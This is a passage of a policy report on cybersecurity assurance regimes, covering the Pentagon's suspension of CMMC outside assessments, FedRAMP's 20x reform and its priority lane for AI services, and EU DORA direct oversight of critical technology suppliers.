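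Davies made a different case in September, saying the department wanted to move away from "point-in-time assessments" because threats change constantly. A three-year certificate does go out of date, but so does a three-year self-assessment, which the department kept. She also complained that CMMC protects data but does nothing to help a manufacturer keep production running during an attack (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). That is a fair description of a program built around confidentiality. CMMC requires contractors to document and manage factory control systems, but assessors don't check those systems against all 110 requirements.

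### What contractors still have to do

The department left in force the contract clause, the NIST requirements, the self-assessments, the yearly affirmations, the limits on postponing requirements and the 180-day deadline. According to Ramish and Prince, CMMC had introduced independent verification and a stricter demand for full compliance, where contractors could previously postpone much more. The suspension reversed only the change in verification. Contractors still owe the government nearly everything they would have owed under Phase II, but the government usually has to rely on their own statements that they comply. A company that overstates its compliance risks a lawsuit under the False Claims Act.

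The department can still send its own assessors to a contractor at any time, or ask for the contractor's documents. It promised "select government-led assessments" during the review but did not say how many.

Large defense companies can also keep requiring certificates from their suppliers. In April, L3Harris Missile Solutions told suppliers that receive CUI to send proof of certification by July 30 where the main contract required it. The July memoranda did not direct companies to drop requirements they had set for their own reasons. Lockheed Martin takes a gentler approach, letting suppliers with Level 2 status, including those that assessed themselves, skip a survey of their security risks. After the suspension, Elbit Systems of America advised its suppliers to check with their buyers before canceling an assessment. The Duffey memorandum did not explain how companies should amend their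 subcontracts, so a small firm's main customer could still require a certificate after the Pentagon had stopped doing so.

### The case for keeping the audits

Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department who led the work on the original CMMC, objected in August to the change of course. In *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it*, Arrington (2026) wanted to improve the program and argued that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard.

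The poor audit results under the contract clause support her. Self-assessment under CMMC is stricter than the old system because a senior official must affirm the result each year and the company can postpone less. But an official who relies on an overconfident IT manager can unknowingly sign a false affirmation.

A small supplier's information can also be as sensitive as a large one's. On August 4, 2026, IEH Corporation, which makes connectors used in Patriot and THAAD missile defense systems, discovered that an attacker had broken into an employee's email account. The company said the attacker could have read engineering documents and possibly export-controlled technical data, although it found no evidence that anyone had taken them. It is impossible to say whether a CMMC assessment would have prevented the break-in. CSIS concludes that the Pentagon has good reason to want more evidence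 than a company's own assurance, whatever the company's size.

The Cyber AB rejected the charge of red tape, calling CMMC's reliance on private assessors "the converse of bureaucracy." It supported cutting duplicate paperwork and unnecessary cost, and admitted that assessors interpreted some requirements inconsistently. The Cyber AB depends on the certification business, so one would expect it to defend certification. Davies announced the suspension without warning the Cyber AB, which two days later called it "another momentary pause." In September she acknowledged the assessors' main worry, that the department needs some way to prove its suppliers follow the rules, and said the department had not yet found one.

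### The review and its options

The department invited comments until August 14 and received more than 1,100 responses, totaling over 10,000 pages. Davies said that more than half favored the pause and some degree of reform. This doesn't show that most contractors wanted to end outside assessment. People with complaints are more likely to write in, five of the seven questions were about cost and administrative burden, and someone could favor a pause to fix the program.

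A breakdown reported in October complicates her account. According to *CMMC Pause*, a summary of Federal News Network's reporting by the security company Hive Systems, internal Pentagon documents covered 997 responses, 509 of them from defense companies. Respondents often complained about the price of software licenses and specialized systems, about documentation, and about not knowing which information they had to protect. Some also named the cost of outside assessments as one of several expenses.

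The Small Business Administration's advocacy office called confusion over what counts as CUI small firms' "most frequently cited concern." Officials who label documents carelessly can bring a supplier into Level 2 unnecessarily, and the supplier may then extend the requirements to its own subcontractors. Davies's office acknowledged that the department's marking was inconsistent. Clearer labels would reduce the number of companies that need Level 2, easing the shortage of assessors without lowering the standard for anyone who holds sensitive information.

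The Senate was considering a bill to give small businesses and newcomers grants of up to $100,000 to pay for Level 2 assessments. Its $50 million in total funding would cover 500 grants of the full amount. The bill stalled in a procedural vote the day after the suspension. In June, three weeks before the suspension, the officials who write the government's general purchasing rules proposed extending CUI protections to nearly every federal contractor, including those that never work for the Pentagon. Their rule would rely on each contractor's own statement of compliance, with no outside assessment.

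Davies had promised to publish the review, which the department expected by early October, and had not ruled out canceling CMMC. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) described more modest short- and medium-term options that emerged late that month. These included better CUI marking, more consistent guidance for assessors, and a clearer explanation of which systems need protection. The task force also considered giving contractors credit for work done under other security standards, changing the deadlines for some repairs, moving to the newer revision of NIST's requirements, and restarting Phase II in a narrower form. At the end of October, the department had approved none of these options and had set no new date for outside assessments.

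## How FedRAMP authorizes cloud services: timelines, costs and the 20x reform

The Pentagon responded to its shortage of assessors by suspending outside assessments. FedRAMP had a bottleneck too, and cloud companies often waited more than a year for a decision. FedRAMP kept its outside assessors but changed the evidence companies must submit. The newer route, FedRAMP 20x, relies heavily on automated checks and no longer requires companies to find a federal agency as a sponsor. The older route, Rev5, stays open to new applicants until June 2027.

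### The older route

Under Rev5, a cloud company normally needs a sponsor, meaning an agency that wants the service and will lead the security review. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) describes how this worked before the reform. The company could first pay a third-party assessor for an optional readiness assessment, to show possible sponsors that it was prepared. Once it had a sponsor, FedRAMP's office met with the company and the sponsor to review the service and the company's plans for closing any gaps.

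The company then finished its system security plan, a document describing how it met each control in its baseline (more than 300 for a moderate service). The assessor wrote a test plan with the agency's input, tested the controls and reported the results. The company wrote a plan of action and milestones listing the weaknesses the assessor had found. The agency read the package, sent back questions and decided whether it could accept the remaining risk. If so, it issued an authority to operate, its formal permission to use the service. FedRAMP's office then did its own review and listed the service as authorized.

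Until 2024 a company could instead apply to the Joint Authorization Board, made up of the chief information officers of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration (GSA). The board accepted only services it prioritized, based partly on demand from agencies. It reviewed fewer than 26 in its last four years, according to FedRAMP (2025).

After authorization, the company had to scan for vulnerabilities every month, keep its plan of action up to date and go through further assessments. It also needed approval before making a significant change to the service. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, complained in 2023 that this approval took four to 12 months and that the delay kept agencies from getting current software.

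The effort was supposed to be worthwhile because other agencies would reuse the package. Each agency still had to issue its own authority to operate, because a service that is safe enough for a public events calendar may not be safe enough for medical records. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says that "far too many people" took an authorization to mean that the whole government had accepted the risk.

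Reuse of FedRAMP authorizations became common. GAO counted 300 authorized services in April 2023. The 24 largest agencies had authorized their use 1,478 times, up from 926 in July 2019, which is an average of about five authorizations per service in 2023.

### Costs and waiting times before the reform

GAO sent questionnaires to six agencies and 13 cloud providers about authorizations they pursued between 2020 and 2022. Eight providers estimated their costs, which ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and averaged about $1.5 million. But the providers didn't all include the same expenses. One provider's figure of $367,000 covered only the assessor's fee, while a small business reported $3 million for its assessor, staff, contractors and changes to its infrastructure.

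Sponsoring a service usually cost an agency between $69,000 and $400,000. The Small Business Administration estimated about $18,000 for each of the two services it sponsored, and the Treasury spent up to $706,000 on one. These figures were also estimates, made by different methods, and GAO said it could not generalize from its small sample to all agencies and providers. Nobody had kept consistent records of actual costs, so OMB could not tell whether FedRAMP was meeting its goal of reducing them.

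Sponsors were hard to find, partly because an agency could save money by waiting for another to go first. The Department of Veterans Affairs estimated that it spent about $380,000 on each of 27 services, or roughly $10 million in all, and other agencies could then reuse that work at much lower cost. Four providers told GAO that they had trouble finding a sponsor, and some agencies wanted a service but didn't want the work of sponsoring it. According to the Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, several agencies sponsored none of the cloud services they used.

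The best figures on how long authorization took come from FedRAMP (2025), which described itself as "operating in crisis" in the autumn of 2024. GAO did not measure this. The final authorization stage alone was taking more than a year and sometimes nearly two. A new service with a sponsor could expect the whole process to take two to three years. FedRAMP had authorized little more than 350 services in 13 years. Nearly 90 were waiting, and it planned to finish only 50 in the coming year. FSCAC, the government's advisory committee on cloud security, asked in a 2024 draft memo why authorization took 18 months.

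FedRAMP's office was only partly to blame. Four agencies told GAO that companies arrived unprepared, with incomplete documents or little understanding of the process. Five said they lacked the money, staff or time to sponsor a service properly. Companies complained that agencies answered slowly and that assessors interpreted the same requirement differently. One company waited several months for the Joint Authorization Board to reply to its requests for an update.

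Many companies also had to rebuild products designed for commercial customers. Two told GAO they had changed their encryption to meet a federal standard, and four ran duplicate systems for tasks such as managing vulnerabilities. FedRAMP later acknowledged that nearly every service it authorized in fiscal years 2023 and 2024 was a special government version, and said such versions cost more and were lower in quality than the commercial ones.

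Nine agencies told OMB that in late 2022 they were using cloud services that FedRAMP had not authorized, despite OMB's rule against it. Officials at the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs said that some of these services met specialized needs and that others predated FedRAMP. GAO also blamed OMB for not adequately checking whether agencies followed the rule. GAO did not find that long waits for authorization were the cause.

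### The authority for the reform

The FedRAMP Authorization Act of 2022 made GSA responsible for speeding up authorizations and gave it a year to find a way to automate security reviews. GSA was still buying software for this when the deadline passed. The law also created a FedRAMP Board to replace the Joint Authorization Board.

OMB's memorandum M-24-15 added more detailed requirements in July 2024. Agencies had to be able to receive security information in machine-readable form, and providers had to be free to update their services without getting approval for each change. In a letter published by FedRAMP (2025), the program's director, Pete Waterman, interpreted the law and the memorandum as together authorizing FedRAMP to set the process that agencies must follow when they assess, authorize and monitor cloud services. He also conceded that most agencies had not updated their own policies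 as the law required, because FedRAMP and its board had not given them a clear starting point.

These powers apply to agencies, and to cloud companies only if they want agencies as customers.

### How FedRAMP cleared its backlog

FedRAMP began clearing its backlog before it had a new process to offer. Starting in December 2024, it moved nearly all its staff to pending applications. The board also let reviewers focus on whether agencies had the information they needed to judge the risk, instead of trying to eliminate all risk themselves. FedRAMP's final reviews soon took less than 30 days.

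FedRAMP authorized 49 providers in fiscal year 2024, according to FedScoop. FedRAMP counts 144 authorizations for fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025, and 131 of them came through the older route. Most of the early gain in speed therefore came from concentrating staff on the backlog and narrowing the final review, and little of it from automation.

The 30 days also cover only FedRAMP's own review of a finished package. A company using Rev5 has to prepare its documents, hire an assessor and wait for its sponsor before the 30 days begin.

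### What a company submits under 20x

GSA announced FedRAMP 20x in March 2025. Under 20x, FedRAMP decides whether a service meets the Key Security Indicators and can be certified, and no agency has to authorize the service first. An agency that wants to use the service must still make its own decision about the risk.

The difference is easiest to see in a single area, such as limiting people's access to what their jobs require.

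| | Rev5 at Class C | 20x |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A least-privilege control and six additions, which include restricting administrator accounts, reviewing privileges, logging administrative actions and blocking other users from them | Persistently reviewed measures that let each user or device reach only what it needs |
| Main evidence from the provider | A written explanation of how it meets each control | Results of checks, with the data behind them |
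| Assessor's task | Test each control against the baseline | Judge whether the provider's method achieves the outcome, and verify the results |

Suppose a provider writes a program that fetches the list of administrators from its cloud account every hour. The program reports a failure if it finds a name that managers have not approved or an account without multifactor authentication. It saves each result in a standard format that an agency's software can read. FedRAMP calls such results machine-readable evidence. Running the check continually, instead of once before an audit, is persistent validation.

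Under FedRAMP's plan for the first pilot, a provider had to mark each check as true, false or partial and link to the evidence. It submitted one version of the results for people and another for software, both with a third-party assessor's verification. FedRAMP's reviewers then questioned the provider and the assessor and took them through tabletop exercises, in which participants discuss how they would handle an imagined emergency. A successful provider received a 12-month authorization. It could still have some failing or partial results, but had to correct them during the year.

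### The two pilots

Phase 1 covered the low level and was open to any company whose software was built for the cloud. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that 26 providers submitted complete packages between May 30 and August 18, 2025. FedRAMP granted the first authorizations in late July, so the fastest applicants waited no more than about two months.

But FedRAMP finished only 13 of the 26 reviews by the end of September, because it had not expected so many applicants. (Its pages differ on whether this led to 12 or 13 authorizations by then.) A government shutdown from October 1 to November 13 then halted its meetings with the remaining applicants.

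FedRAMP considered some submissions excellent and others "terribly confusing." The largest group came from companies that sell compliance software, which had an interest in showing that their products worked with the new process. FedRAMP also concluded that assessors would have to use more judgment, evaluating a provider's security decisions instead of going down a list of controls checking for the minimum.

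Phase 2 tested the moderate level from November 18, 2025 to the end of March 2026. FedRAMP was more selective than in Phase 1. It accepted only companies that had passed Phase 1, AI services it had agreed to prioritize, and a few kinds of product it considered critical, such as compliance tools. Applicants had to present a proposal before taking part.

FedRAMP received 14 qualifying submissions. It authorized the first three providers, Confluent, Meridian and Paramify, on March 6, 2026, about three months after selecting them, and had authorized six more by April 27. The first three had already passed Phase 1, and FedRAMP had picked them for the quality of their proposals, so a typical company would probably take longer.

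The pilots show that well-prepared companies can get through the process in months. How much it costs them is unclear, because FedRAMP's accounts of the two phases give no figures comparable to GAO's. A company that avoids writing hundreds of pages may spend some of the savings on engineers' time, since FedRAMP found that providers had to involve their engineers heavily.

### The Consolidated Rules of June 2026

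FedRAMP had hoped to open 20x to everyone at the low and moderate levels by January 2026, but did not do so until the end of August, under a single set of rules for both routes. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced these Consolidated Rules on June 25.

The rules replace "authorization" with "certification" so that people stop confusing FedRAMP's decision with an agency's. A provider in Class A, the new entry level, has 12 months after gaining its first federal customer to begin moving to a higher class.

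Instead of writing a system security plan, providers keep a record of the security decisions they have made, because FedRAMP considers a company's plans less relevant than what it has done. A list of accepted weaknesses replaces the plan of action and milestones. FedRAMP says companies mostly used that plan to tolerate weaknesses for long periods. Rev5 providers must also replace most of their Word and Excel templates with machine-readable files.

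Some of the changes make the rules stricter. Providers must look for all kinds of weaknesses, including those a monthly scan would miss, and must sometimes report an incident within 15 minutes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Other changes relax the rules. FedRAMP now expects government-validated encryption only for sensitive data, and it no longer assumes that all of a federal customer's data is sensitive. Providers must document where they use such encryption, and agencies must check that this meets their needs.

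Providers already in the program have until early 2028 to finish the transition.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| July 4, 2026 | New 20x applications must follow the Consolidated Rules |
| August 3, 2026 | 20x opens for Class A |
| August 10, 2026 | Some Rev5 applicants can temporarily apply without a sponsor, including companies that have lost theirs |
| August 31, 2026 | 20x opens for Classes B and C |
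| January 1, 2027 | The rules become mandatory for existing 20x services and new Rev5 applications, and start to become so for existing Rev5 services |
| June 11, 2027 | FedRAMP stops accepting new Rev5 applications |
| February 1, 2028 | The last grace periods end, and services that don't follow the rules lose their certification |
| December 31, 2028 | Existing Rev5 certifications remain active until at least this date, and the 2026 rules expire by then |

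FedRAMP's *Important Deadlines* rules out extensions past the default grace period. A provider that loses its certification can regain it by showing that it follows the rules, and FedRAMP will take no other punitive action. The FedRAMP Authorization Act is due to expire in December 2027, before the last grace periods end, so Congress would have to renew the law for the transition to finish under it.

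The plan for Class D is the least settled. FedRAMP originally planned to start a pilot for the high level between July and September 2026, aimed at the largest cloud infrastructure companies. In September it was still asking for comments on how to organize the work, and it published proposed requirements for a pilot of cloud-hosted services on October 15, according to its changelog. No service had a Class D certification under 20x by early November. If Class D is delayed much further, a new service for the government's most sensitive unclassified work could have no way to apply after Rev5 closes in June 2027.

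### The priority lane for AI services

In August 2025 FedRAMP began moving certain AI products to the front of the line. GSA (2025) said that the FedRAMP Board and the council of federal chief information officers had recommended it. The lane is for conversational AI that federal employees would use routinely, and FedRAMP (2025) lists five conditions that a product must meet:

- It has the account management and access features that large organizations need.
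- It keeps each customer's data separate, and nothing a model learns from that data leaves the customer's environment without permission.
- At least five major agencies want it, or the council of chief information officers recommends it.
- Agencies can buy it through GSA's main purchasing program.
- It can meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance.

The second condition protects the government's data. Nothing on the list requires a company to protect its model weights from theft.

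ChatGPT was the first product to join the list, on September 2, 2025. OpenAI aimed to finish certification at the low level by early November, but the government shutdown intervened. FedRAMP lists the certification date as January 9, 2026, a little over four months after ChatGPT joined the list. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform, which lets other software use its models, had reached the moderate level.

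Google's Gemini for Government also took part in the pilots. It had a Class B pilot certification by November 3, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026). Perplexity, which sells an AI search service, had just become the first company to earn a full Class C certification under the Consolidated Rules.

Anthropic had begun the 20x process but had no certification from it. Its models had reached agencies another way. In June 2025 Anthropic announced that agencies could use two Claude models for work at the high level through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. The company's help pages now also list its own Claude for Government and Google's Vertex as ways to use Claude at that level. According to those pages, Claude Enterprise, its regular product for businesses, has no FedRAMP authorization.

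| Product | Route | Level | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform | 20x pilot | Class C (Moderate) | Certified |
| Gemini for Government | 20x pilot | Class B (Low) | Certified |
| Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform | Full 20x | Class C (Moderate) | Certified |
| Anthropic's 20x product | Full 20x | Not yet stated | In preparation |
| Claude through Amazon Bedrock | Amazon's cloud | High | Available since June 2025 |

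FedRAMP certifies a particular service, not the company that provides it. An agency can therefore use Claude at the FedRAMP High level in Amazon's cloud while Anthropic's main business product remains uncertified. Neither fact is much evidence of how Anthropic protects the model weights on its own research systems.

The speed of 20x matters to OpenAI after certification as well as before. Under the older process, a new feature could have waited months for approval. OpenAI plans to add features by notifying the government of significant changes, and hopes to narrow the gap between its government and commercial products. This suits an industry that releases new models every few months, but it also means the service an agency uses may soon differ substantially from the one reviewers examined.

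In December 2025 FedRAMP said it would act as the assessor for the first three AI services, a role it had never taken before. This removed one familiar conflict of interest, since no supplier was paying for its own assessment. But the same office was checking the evidence, deciding on certification and helping agencies adopt the products, at a time when OMB expected rapid adoption across the government. Waterman wrote in the letter that all three would probably finish in January.

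### What automated evidence can and cannot show

A check that runs every hour can catch a mistake that a yearly audit might miss for months. It can also cover every account and machine the provider knows about, while a human assessor might only have time for a sample. Over time, the results record how often things go wrong and how quickly the provider fixes them. Waterman and his chief of staff make this case for moving away from assessments that capture a single moment in Fed Gov Today's *FedRAMP 20x Is Recasting Compliance as Continuous Trust*. Davies made the same complaint about CMMC's three-year certificates, but the Pentagon had nothing ready to replace them.

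However, the provider decides what to check and usually writes the code for the checks. If its inventory leaves out an old server, every check can pass while that server remains open to attack. A check can confirm that a company keeps logs, but not that the person reading them would recognize an intruder. Checks are also poorly suited to finding design flaws, because providers write tests only for problems they have thought of.

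Someone independent therefore has to examine the checks. After Phase 2, FedRAMP said that assessors' review of the validation code was one of the practices that had significantly sped up its own work. In the same account, the assessors who took part made perhaps the most useful criticism of 20x. They liked working closely with providers but did not know how deeply to test or how much to cover. With a list of 300 controls, an assessor at least knows when the job is finished. Without one, two assessors could examine similar services quite differently and both recommend certification.

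FedRAMP has agreed that assessors need more guidance. It also responds that the old process encouraged "checkbox compliance and performative security," and there is some evidence for this. GAO heard that assessors were inconsistent under Rev5 too. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reported that FedRAMP had authorized a major Microsoft product although the company could not fully explain how it protected sensitive data. Long documents and years of review did not settle the reviewers' doubts in that case. This weakens the argument for going back to the old process, but it doesn't show that automated evidence would have settled those doubts.

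Other tests can catch some of what automation misses. FedRAMP now runs quarterly emergency tests of the inboxes that providers keep for urgent security messages. Tabletop exercises involve questioning people directly. Neither is as thorough as hiring skilled attackers to try to break in, and that thoroughness matters more for a target of foreign intelligence services than for most office software.

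Both routes leave the decision about risk to the agency. Under 20x, an agency may receive far more information than before, and more current information. But an agency with few security experts may simply accept the certification.

FedRAMP is also short of staff. It entered fiscal year 2026 with nearly ten vacant full-time positions during a federal hiring freeze, and called hiring and keeping qualified staff its biggest risk. By July 2026, current and former fellows of a program for early-career technologists made up a significant part of its federal team. Nearly 100 products had begun the 20x process by November, and FedRAMP wants thousands of certified services. A small staff could review thousands only by relying heavily on the automated results and on the assessors who vouch for them.

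## How DORA puts critical technology suppliers under direct supervision

A defense contractor may need a CMMC status before it can win a contract, and a cloud company normally needs FedRAMP's approval before agencies use its service. Under DORA, a technology company can serve a European bank without a certificate, but every financial firm must write certain terms into its technology contracts, and EU authorities directly oversee the few suppliers the financial system depends on most.

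### The limits of contract terms

Contract terms cover every supplier, however small. If a supplier breaks its promises, a bank can demand repairs, claim damages or end the contract, and the bank's supervisor can penalize the bank for accepting a weak contract. But a regional bank has little leverage over Amazon or Microsoft, and it sees only its own contracts. Forty banks could each sensibly decide to move their payments to the same data center without knowing about the others.

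Failures at suppliers are common enough to worry supervisors. The first annual report on incidents under DORA attributed a third of technology failures to outside companies (Walker, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, 2026). Denis Beau, first deputy governor of the Bank of France, linked 60% of major incidents in France to suppliers, according to the Czech news report *Evropské banky v zajetí amerických technologií* (První zprávy, 2026). His figure includes incidents connected only indirectly with a supplier, which may explain part of the difference.

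Direct oversight is meant to deal with this shared dependence.

### How the authorities choose critical suppliers

The choice starts with the registers of technology contracts that financial firms have to keep. National supervisors collect them and pass them to the three European supervisory authorities, which can then see how many firms depend on the same company. Article 31 of DORA, reproduced with the rest of the law in Elvinger Hoss Prussen's *DORA (Digital Operational Resilience Act)* (2026), tells the authorities to consider four criteria:

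- how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services, given the number of firms it serves and the size of their assets
- how important those firms are to the financial system
- how far they rely on the supplier for critical or important functions, whether directly or through subcontractors
- how hard the supplier would be to replace, because it has few competitors or because moving data and systems elsewhere would be difficult

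The authorities first apply numerical criteria to the combined registers. They then examine the remaining suppliers against five more sub-criteria and may use any other information they have, according to *ESAs release guide on DORA oversight of critical third-party providers*, the law firm Arendt's summary of the authorities' 2025 guide.

A company that runs the payment systems of four of Europe's largest banks is much more likely to come under direct supervision than one that sells appointment software to 500 insurance brokers. The payments company has far fewer customers, but they matter more, depend on it for a critical function, and couldn't replace it quickly.

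A company that appears to meet the criteria for designation has six weeks to respond before the authorities decide. A supplier that hasn't been designated can apply. According to the EBA, the applicant pays a fixed fee of €50,000 and gets an answer within six months. The authorities judge the application by the same criteria, so paying the fee doesn't guarantee designation.

The authorities published their first list on November 18, 2025, in ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The list has 19 providers, grouped here by their main business.

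| Type of business | Designated suppliers |
|---|---|
| Cloud services and software | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP |
| IT services and consulting | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services |
| Data centers | Equinix, InterXion |
| Telecommunications | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| Financial data and technology | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk |

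The law firm Morgan Lewis wrote in *DORA* that some companies missing from the list arguably met the criteria too. It cited recent global outages, including one on the day the list came out, as a reminder that banks also depend on their suppliers' suppliers. The authorities can reach some of the companies left off the list indirectly, by examining how a designated supplier manages its subcontractors.

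### The Lead Overseer and its staff

One of the three authorities becomes the Lead Overseer for each designated supplier, depending on the supplier's customers. If banks hold most of the assets among the financial firms the supplier serves, the banking authority leads. The choice matters less in practice because the three authorities run their oversight through a single joint directorate.

A joint examination team helps the Lead Overseer with each supplier. Its members come from the European authorities and from the national supervisors of the firms that use the supplier. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, also contributes dedicated staff.

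Suppliers pay for this oversight through annual fees, which must cover the authorities' costs and vary with each supplier's turnover. They can't switch to another overseer, whereas a contractor under CMMC can choose the outside assessor it pays, which gives the assessor a reason to please the contractor.

### Examinations and recommendations

Each year the overseers assess the risks a supplier poses and write an examination plan for it. They collect organization charts, technology budgets, security test results and audited accounts, and meet the supplier regularly. If they need something the plan doesn't cover, they can ask for it informally or require it through a binding decision. During an inspection, inspectors can enter offices and data centers and seal rooms or records for as long as the inspection requires.

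These powers are weaker outside the EU, where many of the largest suppliers have their headquarters. DORA lets banks use a designated supplier from outside the EU only if the supplier sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation. But overseers can inspect premises outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the country's authorities don't object. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported doubts about how much control these rules give regulators over cloud companies in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*. A European subsidiary may have little say in how engineers at headquarters design the service.

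When the overseers find a problem, the Lead Overseer issues a recommendation, which is not an order. Suppose inspectors discover that a cloud company takes 90 days to install urgent security patches, and the Lead Overseer recommends 14. The process would then run as follows:

1. The recommendation comes with a priority level and a timetable. The company has 30 days to explain how the change would affect its customers outside finance, and to propose ways of limiting any harm.
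2. Within 60 days of receiving the recommendation, the company must say whether it will follow it or give reasons for refusing.
3. If the company doesn't reply, or the Lead Overseer finds its reasons insufficient, the Lead Overseer must publish the company's name and describe the type of non-compliance.
4. National supervisors tell the banks that use the service about the risk. Each bank has to deal with it, perhaps by moving its most sensitive systems elsewhere.
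5. If a bank does too little, its national supervisor can, as a last resort, make it suspend all or part of the service until the company has dealt with the risk. The supervisor can also make the bank end the contract.

No one can use DORA to order the cloud company to install its patches faster. The only binding order about the service goes to the bank.

### The daily penalty

The Lead Overseer can fine a supplier only for obstructing its work, which means refusing to hand over information, blocking an inspection or failing to report what it did about a recommendation. It cannot fine a supplier that cooperates fully but declines to fix the problem.

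The supplier first gets at least 30 days to comply. After that, the Lead Overseer can charge it for every day of delay:

maximum daily penalty = 1% × (worldwide annual turnover ÷ 365)

Payments stop when the supplier complies, or after six months at the latest. A supplier with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion takes in an average of €100 million a day, so it would owe up to €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months.

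The maximum fine is therefore about 0.5% of a company's annual turnover. The Lead Overseer can charge less, depending on how serious and deliberate the refusal was, and must normally publish the penalty. The fine and publicity are probably enough to make most companies answer letters and admit inspectors, since few would pay €1 million a day to withhold an audit report. But a supplier that refuses to carry out an expensive redesign faces no fine.

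### Whether a bank could really stop using the service

If a supplier does not follow a recommendation, national supervisors can make banks stop using its service. But the authorities designate suppliers partly because they are hard to replace, so suspending a cloud company's service could interrupt the payments that DORA is supposed to protect. Most of the immediate harm would fall on banks and their customers. DORA requires national supervisors to consider this risk and to give banks time to arrange an exit.

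Supervisors do have less drastic options. They could suspend a single service, or stop banks from putting new systems on that service while existing ones keep running. A supplier publicly found to have ignored a security warning could also lose customers well beyond finance. These options make the threat more believable, though a supplier might still expect supervisors to hesitate. In December 2026, Beau publicly doubted whether the authorities' powers were enough to bring about changes at the largest technology companies.

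Designation may also affect contracts. Morgan Lewis expected suppliers to argue that customers need fewer controls of their own once regulators oversee the supplier. A bank that accepted this would be relying on an overseer that can only make recommendations. The ECB has said that oversight should "complement, not substitute" a bank's own risk management, according to *One year into DORA application* by IBM, one of the 19 designated suppliers.

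### The British alternative

The United Kingdom gave its regulators stronger powers over suppliers' conduct. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if a failure of its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority can then write binding rules for the company and direct it to take specific action.

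A British regulator could therefore order the cloud company in the earlier example to install its patches within 14 days. If the company refused, the regulator could censure it publicly or restrict the services it provides to financial firms. The Act doesn't provide for fines like DORA's daily penalty, and banning a supplier would be as disruptive in Britain as in the EU. Even so, the regulator's direction is legally binding, unlike a DORA recommendation, which a company can reject as long as it explains why.

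The same large companies serve the EU and British markets, so regulators on both sides have agreed to cooperate. They signed a memorandum on overseeing critical suppliers in January 2026, according to Business Quarter. The EU authorities first had to establish that British rules would keep shared information confidential. EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, lists those rules as equivalent to the EU's.

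### Tests that imitate real attackers

DORA also requires some financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which skilled testers attack a firm using the methods of the groups most likely to target it. This is much more elaborate than the yearly test at CMMC's highest level.

Supervisors choose the firms based on their importance to the financial system, their technology risks and how mature their systems are. The European Commission's rules, in Delegated Regulation 2025/1190, start with systemically important banks, clearing houses and the largest payment companies, exchanges and insurers. Very small firms are exempt. A chosen firm must run a test at least every three years, although its supervisor can ask for more or less frequent tests.

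An outside intelligence provider first studies which attackers might target the firm, what they want and how they usually get in. The firm's control team, a handful of employees who know about the test, then uses this research to select at least three scenarios. In one scenario for a payments bank, criminals might trick an employee into giving up a password and then try to send fraudulent transfers.

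The testers then spend at least 12 weeks trying to carry out the scenarios against the live systems that support the firm's critical or important functions. The firm's defenders don't know that it is a test. Attacking a copy of the system would be safer, but a copy would lack the forgotten accounts and hurried employees that real intruders exploit. The control team can stop the test if it threatens to disrupt the business. Afterward the testers and defenders review the attack together, the firm plans its repairs, and the supervisor confirms that the test met the requirements.

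The largest banks, which the ECB supervises directly, must hire outside testers. Other firms can use their own staff if their supervisor approves, but must hire outside testers for every third test.

The financial firm is responsible for testing. If the test covers a supplier's systems, the firm has to secure the supplier's participation, and Article 30 requires the contract to oblige the supplier to take part where its service supports a critical or important function. If a cloud company has reason to worry that a test attack on a bank's systems will affect the cloud company's other customers, it can agree to a pooled test, in which it hires the testers and one bank directs the work on behalf of several.

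Such a test produces better evidence than a list of controls because it shows whether a capable attacker gets through. But it covers only a few scenarios every three years and depends heavily on the testers' skill. Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026) summarizes a March 2026 seminar at which an industry speaker valued the tests as much for teaching firms to react and recover as for finding weaknesses. Participants also raised the possibility of extending the tests to other critical sectors.

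### The first year of direct oversight

Oversight of the 19 suppliers has been fully operational since January 2026, according to an article in a conference publication by Eurofi, a European think tank on financial regulation. The starting staff was about 30 supervisors, fewer than two per supplier, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. National supervisors and the ECB add people to the examination teams, but the suppliers include several of the world's largest technology companies, so the overseers can examine only a small part of what each supplier does.

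Outsiders can learn little about how these examinations are going. DORA requires the Lead Overseer to name a supplier publicly when it penalizes one or when a supplier fails to justify rejecting a recommendation. A supplier that has not been named may have accepted the overseers' recommendations, or the overseers may have missed its weaknesses.

The authorities are supposed to update the list every year. IBM expected them to use 2026 data to reassess which suppliers are critical. In early December 2026, press reports still referred to the 19 companies listed the year before.

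The Commission has begun asking how well the law works. Its financial services commissioner, Maria Luís Albuquerque, met financial firms, consumer groups and others on October 27 and said the rules must "work well in practice," according to The Brussels Times' *EU assesses crypto and cyber resilience laws amid calls for improvement* (2026). In its formal review, due by January 2028, the Commission could consider Beau's doubts about the authorities' powers.

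### AI developers and the next lists

No company that specializes in developing AI models is on the list. Google trains frontier models, but the authorities designated its cloud business.

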